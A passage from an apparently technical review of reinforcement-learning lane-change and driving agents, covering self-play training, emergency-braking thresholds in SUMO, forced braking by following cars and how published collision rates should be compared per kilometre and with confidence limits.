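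Changes in density seem to matter more when the observations are also wrong. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports tests at two traffic densities. With very small observation errors, every method coped with both densities. With larger errors, PPO and two other standard algorithms did worse in the denser traffic. A fourth method, FNI, saw its success rate in that traffic fall from around 80 to below 10 per cent as the errors grew. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), most methods failed almost completely under attack in dense traffic, while the paper's own method still succeeded in nearly every episode under moderate attack.

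A likely reason is that a wrong lane change often ends in an empty space in light traffic but in a collision in dense traffic. But density alone can make a weak agent fail, as it did with the standard PPO agent in Shu and colleagues' tests. Both studies of attacks found their own method to be the best, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation when a drive starts from an unusual position. *V-Max* (2025) reports that random shifts in the starting state greatly worsened the performance of a driver trained to imitate recorded humans, but only slightly worsened that of one trained by reinforcement learning. A driver trained by reinforcement learning makes mistakes during training and practices recovering from them, while recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovery.

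### Training among many kinds of driver

One can train the agent in traffic so varied that little remains unfamiliar, instead of detecting unfamiliar traffic. In self-play, the other vehicles use the same learned policy as the agent, so their behaviour changes as the policy improves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training took under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000 at the rates the paper used.

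Each of the agent's 12 actions combines one of four forward jerks (−15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³) with one of three sideways jerks (−4, 0 or 4 m/s³), where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. No single action is a lane change, so the agent must discover how to change lanes through a series of small sideways adjustments. In training, it chooses an action every 0.3 seconds, so choosing the strongest negative jerk twice in a row takes a car from steady speed to its maximum braking of 5 m/s².

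The variety comes from randomizing the drivers. Each one receives its own reward weights for collisions, comfort, lane keeping and red lights, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. The policy is given the weights of the driver it controls but not those of the others. Up to 5 per cent of vehicles occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The training therefore includes events like the sudden stop that was missing from the 2020 DQN's training.

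The trained policy drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. That is an average of about 20 km/h, so the result describes city driving. Conditions in the test were much less varied than in training. A copy of the same policy, with weights that favoured safety, drove every vehicle and made decisions more often, and there was less random disturbance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with people who make mistakes.

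The policy's results among other kinds of driver are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar traffic. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes based on recorded drives, with IDM controlling the other cars. The researchers judged only five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault. That is still one for every 20 hours of driving, compared with one incident in about 153,000 hours when it drove among copies of itself. The gap overstates the effect of unfamiliar drivers, because the scenes contain many difficult interactions and some faulty data. Even so, the 3 million kilometres cannot be used as an estimate for mixed traffic.

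Distelzweig and colleagues measured this effect by training a PPO agent through self-play with a simple fixed reward, then changing only the surrounding drivers in 1,000 difficult scenes. The table shows the share of scenes in which the agent, a rule-based planner, and a combination of the two each caused a collision.

| Surrounding drivers | Self-play agent | Rule-based planner | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
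| The self-play agent's own kind | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| A network that imitates humans | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% |

Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, which makes collisions more likely for any agent. But the self-play agent's collision rate was five times as high with replayed drivers as with IDM traffic, while the planner's rate nearly doubled. The planner's collision rates were low, but it reached its goal in only 21 to 31 per cent of these scenes, against 64 to 97 per cent for the self-play agent. The combined system uses the planner first and turns to the learned policy only when none of the planner's 15 proposals is acceptable. The 2020 design does the reverse, with a fixed rule taking over from the learned policy.

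Longer training did not steadily reduce the collision rate against IDM traffic, even over 100 billion steps. Random reward weights, as in Gigaflow, may help more at very large scale. But in the smaller version that Distelzweig and colleagues trained, the "normal" driving style still caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of scenes with IDM traffic.

More varied roads had a clearer effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests with IDM traffic. The rate fell to 5.8 per cent with 1,000 maps and 3.2 per cent with 10,000, but did not improve further with 50,000, where it was 3.8 per cent. Half an hour of human driving data also helped when maps were scarce, cutting the rate with 100 maps from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent. Human data addresses another weakness of self-play. Agents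 that learn only from one another may develop driving habits that people do not share, a problem that *SPACeR* (2025) describes as divergence from human behaviour.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the Gigaflow results in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with mixed success. They trained agents on a map of Tartu in Estonia and tested them in CARLA. The agent that was better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's, but it scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Much of the gap came from breaking traffic rules. The agent sometimes used the oncoming lane to get round a red light, because the penalty applied only to the stop line in its own lane. The researchers also had to vary the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent in training. Without this, the agents made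 no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently to the controls.

Self-play can give an agent far more experience of erratic drivers than SUMO's default traffic. However, *SHRED* (2026) notes that all road users in Gigaflow, including pedestrians, share one motion model and one network, so the variety comes mainly from their settings. A self-play agent also returns an action in every situation and gives no warning when the situation is new, unless the designer adds an uncertainty estimate. Self-play could widen the agent's experience while an ensemble detects situations still outside it, but none of these studies tests that combination on motorway lane changes.

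## Emergency braking by the agent and by the cars around it

The truck that Hoel and colleagues trained in 2020 brakes hard when a traffic scene is too unfamiliar. Hard braking also has other causes, and "emergency braking" can refer to any of them. An agent may choose its strongest brake because it has learned that braking earns more reward than driving on (chosen braking). A safety rule may override the agent and apply the brakes (imposed braking). Another car may have to brake hard because the agent has moved in front of it (forced braking).

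Braking by the agent's own choice can be good driving, for example when traffic ahead stops. If the agent forces another car to brake, that is usually a sign of a bad lane change, but the drive still counts as collision-free if the other car slows down in time.

### Thresholds for hard braking

According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page, a passenger car by default aims to brake at no more than 4.5 m/s². If that is not enough to reach a safe speed, it can brake at up to 9 m/s², its emergency deceleration. By default, SUMO warns of emergency braking only when a car uses its full emergency deceleration.

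| Deceleration | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | Hardest brake the agent can choose | Hoel and colleagues, 2018 |
| 4 m/s² | Most that MOBIL lets a lane change demand of the new follower | Hoel and colleagues, 2018 |
| 4 m/s² | Hardest brake the agent can choose, and the fallback action | Hoel and colleagues, 2020 |
| Above 4.5 m/s² | Forced braking that costs the agent a penalty | Hoel and colleagues, 2020 |
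| 4.5 m/s² | Emergency braking limit for vehicles | Ye and colleagues |
| 4.5 m/s² | Normal braking limit for a car | SUMO |
| 9 m/s² | Emergency braking limit for a car | SUMO |

The 2018 agent's hardest braking slows the truck by 32 km/h in one second, while the 2020 agent's slows it by 14 km/h, so counts of "hard braking" from the two studies would not be comparable. In the 2020 design, braking chosen by the agent and braking imposed on it are equally strong, so a record of decelerations alone does not show which one occurred. Serin and Soodla (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making for Heavy Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained truck agents for junctions and roundabouts. Their agents always braked at 4 m/s², even for a routine stop before a junction.

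SUMO's documentation is inconsistent about the emergency braking limit. Its *Safety* page gives the default as the normal braking limit, 4.5 m/s² for cars. If that were correct, under default settings no car could brake harder than 4.5 m/s², and the 2020 penalty for forced braking could never apply. Anyone measuring forced braking should therefore set the emergency limit explicitly.

### How hard a follower must brake after a cut-in

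Suppose a truck driving at 25 m/s moves into the next lane 20 metres ahead of a car doing 35 m/s. The closing speed $\Delta v$ is 10 m/s. If the truck holds its speed and the car's driver reacts after a time $t$, the car needs a deceleration of at least

$$b = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\,t)}$$

where $g$ is the gap at the moment of the cut-in. With no reaction time, this is 100/40, or 2.5 m/s². After a delay of one second, the gap has shrunk to 10 metres and the car needs 5 m/s².

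SUMO by default counts any gap below 2.5 metres as a collision, so its cars have less room than the formula assumes. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Reaction time | Gap when braking starts | Braking to avoid contact | Braking to avoid a collision in SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 0.1 s | 19 m | 2.6 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 10 m | 5.0 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
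| 1.5 s | 5 m | 10.0 m/s² | 20.0 m/s² |

With a one-second delay, the follower brakes harder than 4.5 m/s², the threshold at which the 2020 reward penalizes the agent. With a 1.5-second delay, even braking at SUMO's emergency limit of 9 m/s² cannot prevent a crash.

Drivers in SUMO react after one time step by default, so this cut-in would require braking at about 5 m/s² with the one-second steps of the 2020 truck study, but only 2.6 m/s² with the 0.1-second steps that Pathare and colleagues used in 2024. The shorter steps make a risky lane change look gentler because the simulated drivers react faster than people can. A user can make SUMO's drivers decide less often, but they still base each decision on traffic as it was only one simulation step earlier.

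MOBIL's limit of 4 m/s² is much stricter than it appears from these figures, because the braking is calculated with IDM, which brakes hard to restore a comfortable distance quickly. With the 2018 settings, IDM would brake at more than 80 m/s² in response to this cut-in, about nine times what a real car can achieve. MOBIL would rule out the lane change at any gap below about 91 metres, although at that distance steady braking at 0.5 to 0.6 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact.

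The IDM settings listed in Hoel et al. (2018) include no upper limit on braking. If the simulation had no other limit, a following car could have braked hard enough to avoid collisions that no real driver could avoid.

### How followers' brakes hide risky lane changes

A policy can complete every test drive without a collision either because it leaves enough room or because the cars behind it brake, and the collision-free rate doesn't show which.

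In the 2020 study, a speeding car hit the ordinary DQN's truck because it could not brake fast enough from 55 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference. At 9 m/s² and with a one-second delay, a car at 35 m/s needs about 16 metres to slow to the truck's 25 m/s, whereas a car at 55 m/s needs 80 metres. A policy that usually leaves 20 metres to the car behind could therefore pass every test among ordinary cars but crash when one is speeding.

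Researchers who want to observe collisions have to counteract the caution of SUMO's drivers. Neill (2021), in *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to increase Traffic Safety in Urban areas*, set every traffic light at his simulated junctions to green in all directions to produce collisions and emergency braking. Serin and Soodla instead made the other cars react as little as possible to the truck, partly so that the agent would have to give way.

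In Serin and Soodla's T-junction test without blocked views, a truck that simply drove out crashed in 30 of 100 cases. Six trained agents each crashed in between 1 and 18 cases. A rule based on time to collision never crashed but ran out of time in 7 cases. At a roundabout, a trained agent crashed in 9 of 100 cases, and in some of these other cars hit it from behind. Serin and Soodla did not repeat the tests with cooperative drivers, so the results don't show how many crashes other drivers would have prevented by braking. They concede that real drivers often stop for a truck making a wide turn.

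In recorded traffic, which Yildirim and colleagues used in their tests, the other cars never brake for the ego vehicle. This is likely to make an agent look more dangerous than it is, whereas SUMO's default traffic is likely to make it look safer than it is.

Collisions can still happen in cooperative traffic. In *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the behaviour of other cars caused collisions even when SUMO drove the ego vehicle. An agent's collision count should therefore be compared with that of SUMO's own driver in the same traffic.

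### Studies that count braking and near misses

Published counts of forced braking are rare. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues did not report the number of near collisions, but they plotted how often the agent chose each of its six actions, including braking. In 2020, they reported no separate count of forced braking or of following too closely. Pathare and colleagues left the forced-braking penalty out of their 2024 reward for simplicity and reported no counts of braking or near collisions. Their agent lost no reward for making a car brake at 5 m/s², as long as it avoided a collision or near collision.

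Standard tests can miss the problem too. *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts a lane change in its fixed scenarios as safe if it causes no collision, and as successful if the car ends up in a different lane. The benchmark also measures the agent's maximum acceleration and, in its random scenarios, speed and the number of lane changes, but it doesn't measure how hard other cars brake. The 20-metre cut-in would therefore count as safe and successful if the follower slowed down in time.

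Three studies do measure braking, but none of them tests a learned lane-change agent on a motorway. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, used a planner that simulates possible futures before each decision. Its task was to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. Crashes were impossible in their simulation, because the program removed every action that would cause one and the other cars followed IDM and MOBIL. They therefore judged safety by the number of times any vehicle braked hard before the ego vehicle reached its lane. The reward for each time step was

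$$R = \mathbf{1}(y_e = y_{\text{target}}) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\dot{x}'_i - \dot{x}_i < -b_{\text{hard}}\,\Delta t\big)$$

The first term is 1 when the ego vehicle is in the target lane. The sum counts the surrounding cars that decelerated faster than $b_{\text{hard}}$, an uncomfortably abrupt rate, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for one car braking hard for one time step equals the reward for one time step in the target lane.

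A planner that knew how each driver behaved did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. Planners that estimated each driver's behaviour from the car's movements did almost as well as the planner that knew it. Avoiding forced braking thus depends partly on predicting how a particular driver will respond, which is hard for an agent that sees only positions and speeds at one moment.

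*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses simulated intersections to measure the number of time steps during which other cars brake and the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another car. One network earns 1 point for getting across and loses 0.1 for each time step in which another car brakes. Another learns to keep as far from other cars as possible. The braking measure counts even gentle braking against the ego vehicle, including when other cars brake for one another, so it is better suited to comparing policies in the same traffic than to counting near misses.

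Neill counted emergency braking and collisions in the same totals, which cover 30 episodes of about 27 simulated minutes each. Each agent in the study controls the cars near one junction.

| Junctions and traffic | SUMO controls the cars | Best action set |
|---|---|---|
| One, light traffic | 327 | 94 |
| One, heavy traffic | 205 | 183 |
| Four, light traffic | 680 | 356 |
| Four, heavy traffic | 1,233 | 504 |

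The first result is a 72 per cent drop in the combined count of collisions and emergency braking. Less emergency braking alone could account for the drop, although the dissertation's abstract describes it as a decrease in collisions. In heavy traffic at one junction, the SUMO-controlled cars got stuck in a traffic jam, which kept their total low because stationary cars don't collide.

The agents at the single junction also raised the average speed in light traffic from 13 to 34 m/s (122 km/h), so any remaining collisions could be far more severe. With a smaller set of actions, the combined count at four junctions was about 15 per cent higher than under SUMO's control.

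SUMO can record short times to collision, along with headways and braking rates, so other researchers could count them as Xu and colleagues did with little extra work. For every lane change, it can also record the gap to the new follower and the gap that would have been safe. These records would show whether a collision-free agent regularly cuts in too closely.

### Hard braking as a fallback

Hard braking helps if the danger is ahead, but it can endanger a car behind. Suppose a truck is driving at 25 m/s and a car is 60 metres behind it in the same lane, driving at 35 m/s. The car's driver reacts after one second. The car can avoid the truck by braking at 1 m/s² if the truck holds its speed, but it needs to brake at 5.9 m/s² if the truck brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s². The fallback would then force the car to brake harder than the 2020 study's own threshold. On a wet road that limits braking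 to 6 m/s², the car would have almost no margin.

A similar problem occurs at simulated traffic lights. According to SUMO, a yellow phase that is too short for the cars' speed makes them brake hard, which can lead to rear-end collisions.

Hoel and colleagues switched on their fallback only after training, so the agent could not learn to avoid situations that trigger it. They suggest that a more advanced safety function could use a continuous measure of confidence instead of a fixed cut-off, slowing the truck gently when the agent is slightly unsure and braking hard only in extreme cases.

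The hardest braking action available to Sunberg and colleagues' planner is also adjustable. It brakes at a moderate, preset rate unless the car needs more to stop safely behind the vehicle ahead, in which case braking can exceed 4 m/s². The calculation ignores the car behind, but the penalty for forced braking discourages the planner from getting into situations that require this action.

How often the safety rule forces the truck to brake shows how much the policy depends on that rule. If the rule intervenes in 1 per cent of one-second decisions, the truck brakes hard every 100 seconds on average. Such an agent might never hit the car ahead, but its safety would come largely from the rule, and each intervention would put the cars behind at risk. Hoel and colleagues suggest that their uncertainty estimate could reduce how often a separate safety layer intervenes.

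## What the published collision rates show

Studies of lane-change agents usually report the share of test drives that ended in a collision. These percentages are hard to compare because a test drive covers about 300 metres at town speed in one study and seven kilometres at motorway speed in another.

### Results side by side

The longest drives are in Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu's *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which repeated an earlier experiment in a simulator made by Udacity, an online education company. Their DQN chose the lane and a fixed controller set the speed. A rule predicted the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours, assuming that the neighbours kept their lane and speed, and rejected any lane change that would bring two cars too close. With the rule, 80 per cent of laps were crash-free, compared with 20 per cent without it.

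The table sets this result beside others for agents with a short list of actions.

| Study | Simulator | Actions | Top speed | Episode | Test episodes | Failures | Safety rule or controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues, 2018, lane only | Own | 3 | 25 m/s | 800 m | 1,000 | 0% (plain network: 2%) | IDM sets speed |
| Hoel and colleagues, 2018, lane and speed | Own | 6 | 25 m/s | 800 m | 1,000 | 0% (plain network: 14%) | None |
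| Hoel and colleagues, 2020, ten networks | SUMO | 10 | 25 m/s | 100 s | 100 | 0% | Fallback switched off |
| Ghimire and colleagues, 2021 | Udacity | 3 | 22 m/s | 6,946 m | Apparently 10 | 20% | Path check |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, combined actions | SUMO | Up to 12 | 25 m/s | 2,200 m | 500 | 29.4% | None |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, delegated speed | SUMO | 8 | 25 m/s | 2,200 m | 500 | 1.6% | IDM sets speed |
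| Shu and colleagues, 2025 | highway-env | 3 | 30 m/s | 60 s | 100 per traffic level | 0%, 2%, 16% | Planner with distance constraints |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2026 | SUMO | 8 | 25 m/s | 3,000 m | 5 per policy | 0% (others not plotted) | Lane-change mask, IDM |
| *SARAD*, 2026 | highway-env | 5 | – | 40 s | Training episodes only | No rate given | Collision predictor |
| Yan and colleagues, 2026, three lanes | CARLA | 4 | 10 m/s | 40 s | 1,000 | 0% | Safe-distance mask |
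| Yan and colleagues, 2026, forced lane changes | CARLA | 4 | 10 m/s | 40 s | 1,000 | 13.4% | Safe-distance mask |

### From episodes to kilometres

A fairer measure is the distance driven per failure. For $n$ test drives with an average length $\bar{d}$ and $k$ failures, it is

$$D = \frac{n\,\bar{d}}{k}$$

In the 2024 experiment, the truck that set its own speed covered 834 kilometres in 500 drives, an average of 1,668 metres each. It had 147 failures, counting both collisions and leaving the road, or one every 5.7 kilometres. With IDM controlling the speed, the truck covered 1,089 kilometres with 8 failures, or one every 136 kilometres. In driving time, that is one failure about every five minutes when the truck set its own speed and about every two hours with IDM.

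The percentages differ by a factor of 18 and the distances by a factor of 24. Failed drives end early, so the worse agent also covered less road, which the percentages don't reflect.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the observed count reasonably well. For results with no failures, the column gives only a lower limit.

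| Test | Distance driven | Failures | Distance per failure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues, 2018, lane and speed | 800 km | 0 | – | Over 267 km |
| Ghimire and colleagues, with path check | 69 km | 2 | 35 km | 10–290 km |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, combined actions | 834 km | 147 | 5.7 km | 4.8–6.7 km |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2024, delegated speed | 1,089 km | 8 | 136 km | 69–315 km |
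| Shu and colleagues, light traffic | 132 km | 0 | – | Over 44 km |
| Shu and colleagues, medium traffic | 111 km | 2 | 56 km | 15–460 km |
| Shu and colleagues, heavy traffic | 96 km | 16 | 6.0 km | 3.7–10 km |
| Pathare and colleagues, 2026, one policy | 15 km | 0 | – | Over 5 km |
| Yan and colleagues, ordinary traffic | 294 km | 0 | – | Over 98 km |
| Yan and colleagues, forced lane changes | 268 km | 134 | 2.0 km | 1.7–2.4 km |

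The distances for Ghimire and colleagues and for Yan and colleagues are calculated as if every drive ran to its full length, so the agents that crashed look slightly better than they were.

Measuring failures per kilometre changes the order of the results. Ghimire and colleagues' agent failed in 20 per cent of its laps, and the truck that set its own speed had a failure rate of 29.4 per cent, but per kilometre the agent failed only about a sixth as often as the truck. Shu and colleagues' agent failed in 16 per cent of its drives in heavy traffic, the lowest of the three rates, but it covered only 6 kilometres per failure, about the same as the truck.

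Failure rates per kilometre can also mislead if speeds differ greatly. When Pathare and colleagues based their truck's reward on realistic revenue and costs, it drove at 2.39 m/s and failed in 3 per cent of drives. It failed once per 29 kilometres, almost five times as often per kilometre as the normal truck with the same IDM controller. Per hour, it failed only half as often as the normal truck, once in 4.4 hours. Failures per kilometre are the better measure for a vehicle meant to cover distance, but a reader who sees only one of the two rates could draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of driving slowly.

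### What a test without collisions can prove

Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of crashing in any one episode. The probability that it completes $n$ episodes without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that still gives a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for more than about 30 episodes. For the 2018 truck's 1,000 episodes, it gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. At 800 metres per episode, that is one crash every 267 kilometres, or one every three hours at 90 km/h. The actual crash rate could be a thousand times lower, but this test alone cannot distinguish a rate that low from one at the limit.

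If a policy has no collisions in 500 episodes, the number in Contreras and colleagues' motorway tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on its collision rate is 0.6 per cent. The limit rises to 3 per cent for 100 episodes and 45 per cent for five. A truck policy that completed all five of its drives in the 2026 study could therefore still crash in almost half of all drives.

The researchers plotted only policies that had no collisions in their five-drive tests, so it would be wrong to add those tests together. In medium traffic, the 22 plotted policies had no collisions in 110 drives, but that total had to be zero because of how the researchers selected the policies.

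Hoel and colleagues have stronger evidence than a single test because they repeated the 1,000 episodes after every 50,000 training steps. The agent that controlled lane and speed had no collisions from 400,000 steps to the end of training at 2 million, which means that each of five trained copies completed 33 consecutive tests without a collision. The network changed a little between tests, so the results do not all describe the same agent, but a training method that often produced dangerous agents would be very unlikely to produce these results.

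The true collision rate is also uncertain when a study records only a few crashes. Mohan and colleagues' highway-env agent crashed in 3 of 100 episodes before any attack, which is consistent with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. For Ghimire and colleagues' 2 crashes in 10 laps, the range is 2.5 to 56 per cent.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of one system. In a four-lane test, Shu and colleagues' agent succeeded in 97.5 per cent of drives with their own reward and in 92.5 per cent with a simpler one. All the success rates in the test are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests 40 drives per version. If so, the agent succeeded 39 times with their reward and 37 times with the simpler one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

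These limits apply only to traffic generated in the same way as the test traffic. If the simulated drivers never cut in, even a million collision-free episodes would not test how the agent responds to a cut-in.

### Choices that shape the figures

A collision rate depends on which episodes researchers choose to count. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues deleted starting positions that made a collision unavoidable, such as a fast vehicle placed just behind a slow one. This is sensible for comparing drivers, since no driver could have avoided those crashes, but it means the published rate covers only avoidable collisions. If 5 in every 1,000 random starts made a collision unavoidable, deleting them would lower every driver's collision rate by half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3 per cent margin.

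Pathare and colleagues (2026) leave every policy that collided out of their plots, which is reasonable because the plots show costs. The error bars show how much the costs of wages and electricity varied over five drives, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the collision rate.

Selection can also happen during training. Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paused training at intervals to run the agent on new scenarios, and kept the version with the highest average reward. This helps avoid ending up with a bad version, but the highest score is probably partly luck. If ten versions of an agent each have a 3 per cent chance of crashing in each episode, and each drives 50 validation episodes, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one finishes without a crash. Estimating the chosen version's crash rate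 fairly therefore requires a fresh set of episodes.

The studies also define failure differently. Pathare and colleagues (2024) include road departures, which a simple ban on leaving the outermost lane would prevent. Shu and colleagues count a drive as failed after either a collision or an "unsolvable issue". Their planner must solve an optimization problem at every step, and they report that two comparison systems often failed because no solution existed. A real car could brake in its lane when this happens, so such a failure need not mean a crash.

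Counting episodes can also hide the size of an accident. Ghimire and colleagues noticed that a "minor" collision by the ego vehicle sometimes set off a series of others behind it. The lap counts as one failure however many cars were involved.

Low speed makes a collision-free record easier to achieve and any collision less serious. At Yan and colleagues' limit of 10 m/s, a car has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it would have at 25 m/s. Their 40-second episodes also covered only about 290 metres on average, so 1,000 episodes cover less than 300 kilometres.

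How hard the other cars can brake matters in the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues limited IDM's braking to 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the ego vehicle cuts in ahead of a car that is 10 m/s faster, that car needs a gap of 5.6 metres to avoid contact when braking at 9 m/s², but only 2.5 metres at 20 m/s², assuming it reacts at once.

Random variation between training runs also adds error, and more test episodes do not reduce it. Serin and Soodla tested six trained agents on the same 100 cases, and the number of crashes ranged from 1 to 18, so anyone who had trained only one agent could have reported either figure. To keep the plot readable, the learning curves in *SARAD* show a single training run per version, chosen as representative. A second run could easily reverse the small gap between its two best versions.

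Weak baselines also make new methods look better. In heavy traffic, the standard DQN in Shu and colleagues' comparison failed in 93 of 100 drives after 165 metres on average, or less than ten seconds of driving. Yan and colleagues' plain DQN was similarly weak, and almost any method would improve on these agents. A car that stays in its lane and uses IDM to set its speed is much harder to beat on safety. Hoel and colleagues' lane-only agent drove roughly this way at its first test, early in training, and completed every episode.

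Alizadeh and colleagues strengthened their MOBIL baseline by tuning its politeness settings until the rule performed at its best. To represent earlier research, they trained a second agent among cars that never changed lanes, then tested it among cars that did. That comparison shows the benefit of training in realistic traffic, but the mismatch put the second agent at a disadvantage.

### Test distances and road mileage

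The tests in the distance table add up to about 3,700 kilometres. Waymo, the robotaxi company, analysed more than 100,000 times that distance: more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) that its cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

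The comparison with Waymo gives only a sense of scale. Waymo's record is not evidence about the simulated agents, because its system is a different one that drives real cars with real sensors. The analysis also counts injury crashes, while the simulations include harmless contact and, by default in SUMO, vehicles that come too close without touching.

The gap could be closed, because simulators can cover long distances quickly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the average for American drivers at one police-reported crash in about 829,000 kilometres. An agent would have to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less often than that. At 25 m/s with one decision a second, that takes 100 million decisions, 50 times as many as Hoel and colleagues used to train one truck agent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion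 kilometres in under ten days.

Driving 2.5 million simulated kilometres without a collision would show that the agent rarely crashes among the simulator's drivers, using its measurements and brakes. It would not show that the agent was as safe as a human driver. A longer test reduces statistical uncertainty but not the difference between the simulation and real roads.

### Recorded traffic, human drivers and real vehicles

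Some researchers have tested agents with three lane choices in recorded traffic. Krasowski and colleagues' agents with a safety check caused no collisions, while Yildirim and colleagues' agents averaged 11 to 13 collisions per test. The results are not directly comparable, because Krasowski and colleagues counted only collisions that the ego vehicle caused.

Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play agent had a collision rate five times as high in recorded traffic as with IDM drivers. Recorded cars move realistically but can't respond to the ego vehicle, and these two differences together raised the rate. Neither rate is a good estimate for real roads, where drivers do react, but more slowly and less predictably than IDM drivers.

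Yan and colleagues had ten participants drive the simulated ego vehicle in virtual reality on a moving platform, in the same two-lane traffic as the agents. The number of other vehicles ranged from 8 to 44, while the agents had trained with 24. The participants drove fairly fast, but their collision-free rate varied with traffic density. The collision-free rate of the researchers' own system stayed close to 100 per cent throughout.

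This result compares the agent with human drivers, but the surrounding cars were simulated in both cases, so it doesn't show how the agent would drive among human drivers. The participants may also have driven worse than they would on a road, because they had to judge distances in a headset and a crash had no consequences.

Alizadeh and colleagues simulated the measurement noise of real driving by adding random errors to the measurements that the agent and MOBIL received. The errors had a standard deviation of 5 per cent in one setting and 15 per cent in another. At 15 per cent, a car 100 metres ahead will often appear 15 metres too close or too far away. Noise reduced the agent's rewards during training, but the trained agent performed significantly better than MOBIL in noisy traffic. This may be because MOBIL calculates accelerations directly from the faulty measurements, while the agent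 had learned from thousands of examples which decisions worked despite the errors.

The agents in the results table drove only simulated vehicles. Yan and colleagues name perception and planning modules as the next steps towards real-world experiments, since their agent still receives exact positions from the simulator. Changing the vehicle can also cause problems, as it did when Sisask and colleagues moved their agents to another simulator. A real truck's brakes and engine respond differently depending on its load.

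### Why simulation can still rank designs

A simulator with wrong absolute collision rates can still show which of two designs is better, because many of its errors affect both equally if they drive in the same traffic. For example, over-cautious following drivers prevent some crashes for both. Researchers can also give both designs identical starting positions so that neither gets easier episodes, as Hoel and colleagues did when they compared each of the agent's drives with the reference driver's.

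Even short tests can reveal large differences. If Ghimire and colleagues ran ten laps for each condition, 8 laps had a crash without the rule and 2 had one with it. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The crash rates themselves remain very uncertain, but the rule almost certainly helped. The project was also a replication of an earlier study, and it confirmed that the rule made the DQN safer, although the frequency of lane changes during training followed a different pattern.

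Rules that reject unsafe lane changes made agents safer in Udacity's simulator, in SUMO and in most of Yan and colleagues' tests in CARLA. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single collision rate. The simulators use different formulas to move cars, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them.

The ranking can still depend on the kind of traffic, so a designer who tests in only one kind could choose the wrong system. In Yan and colleagues' two-lane tests, a simple check of each action was safer in ordinary traffic than a takeover by IDM, but much less safe when other cars forced their way across. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play agent did better than a rule-based planner when the other cars were copies of the agent, and worse among all other drivers.

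Good designs are also harder to tell apart than bad ones. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 1 and 2 per cent requires about 2,300 drives for each design. The usual 100 drives are enough to reject a poor agent, which is useful because an agent that crashes in cooperative, predictable traffic is not ready for anything harder, but they are too few to show which of two nearly collision-free agents is safer.

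Testing in more difficult traffic can take fewer drives to show a difference between agents with similar records. Yan and colleagues' full system and the simple action check both had perfect records in ordinary two-lane traffic, but their results differed in tests with forced lane changes.
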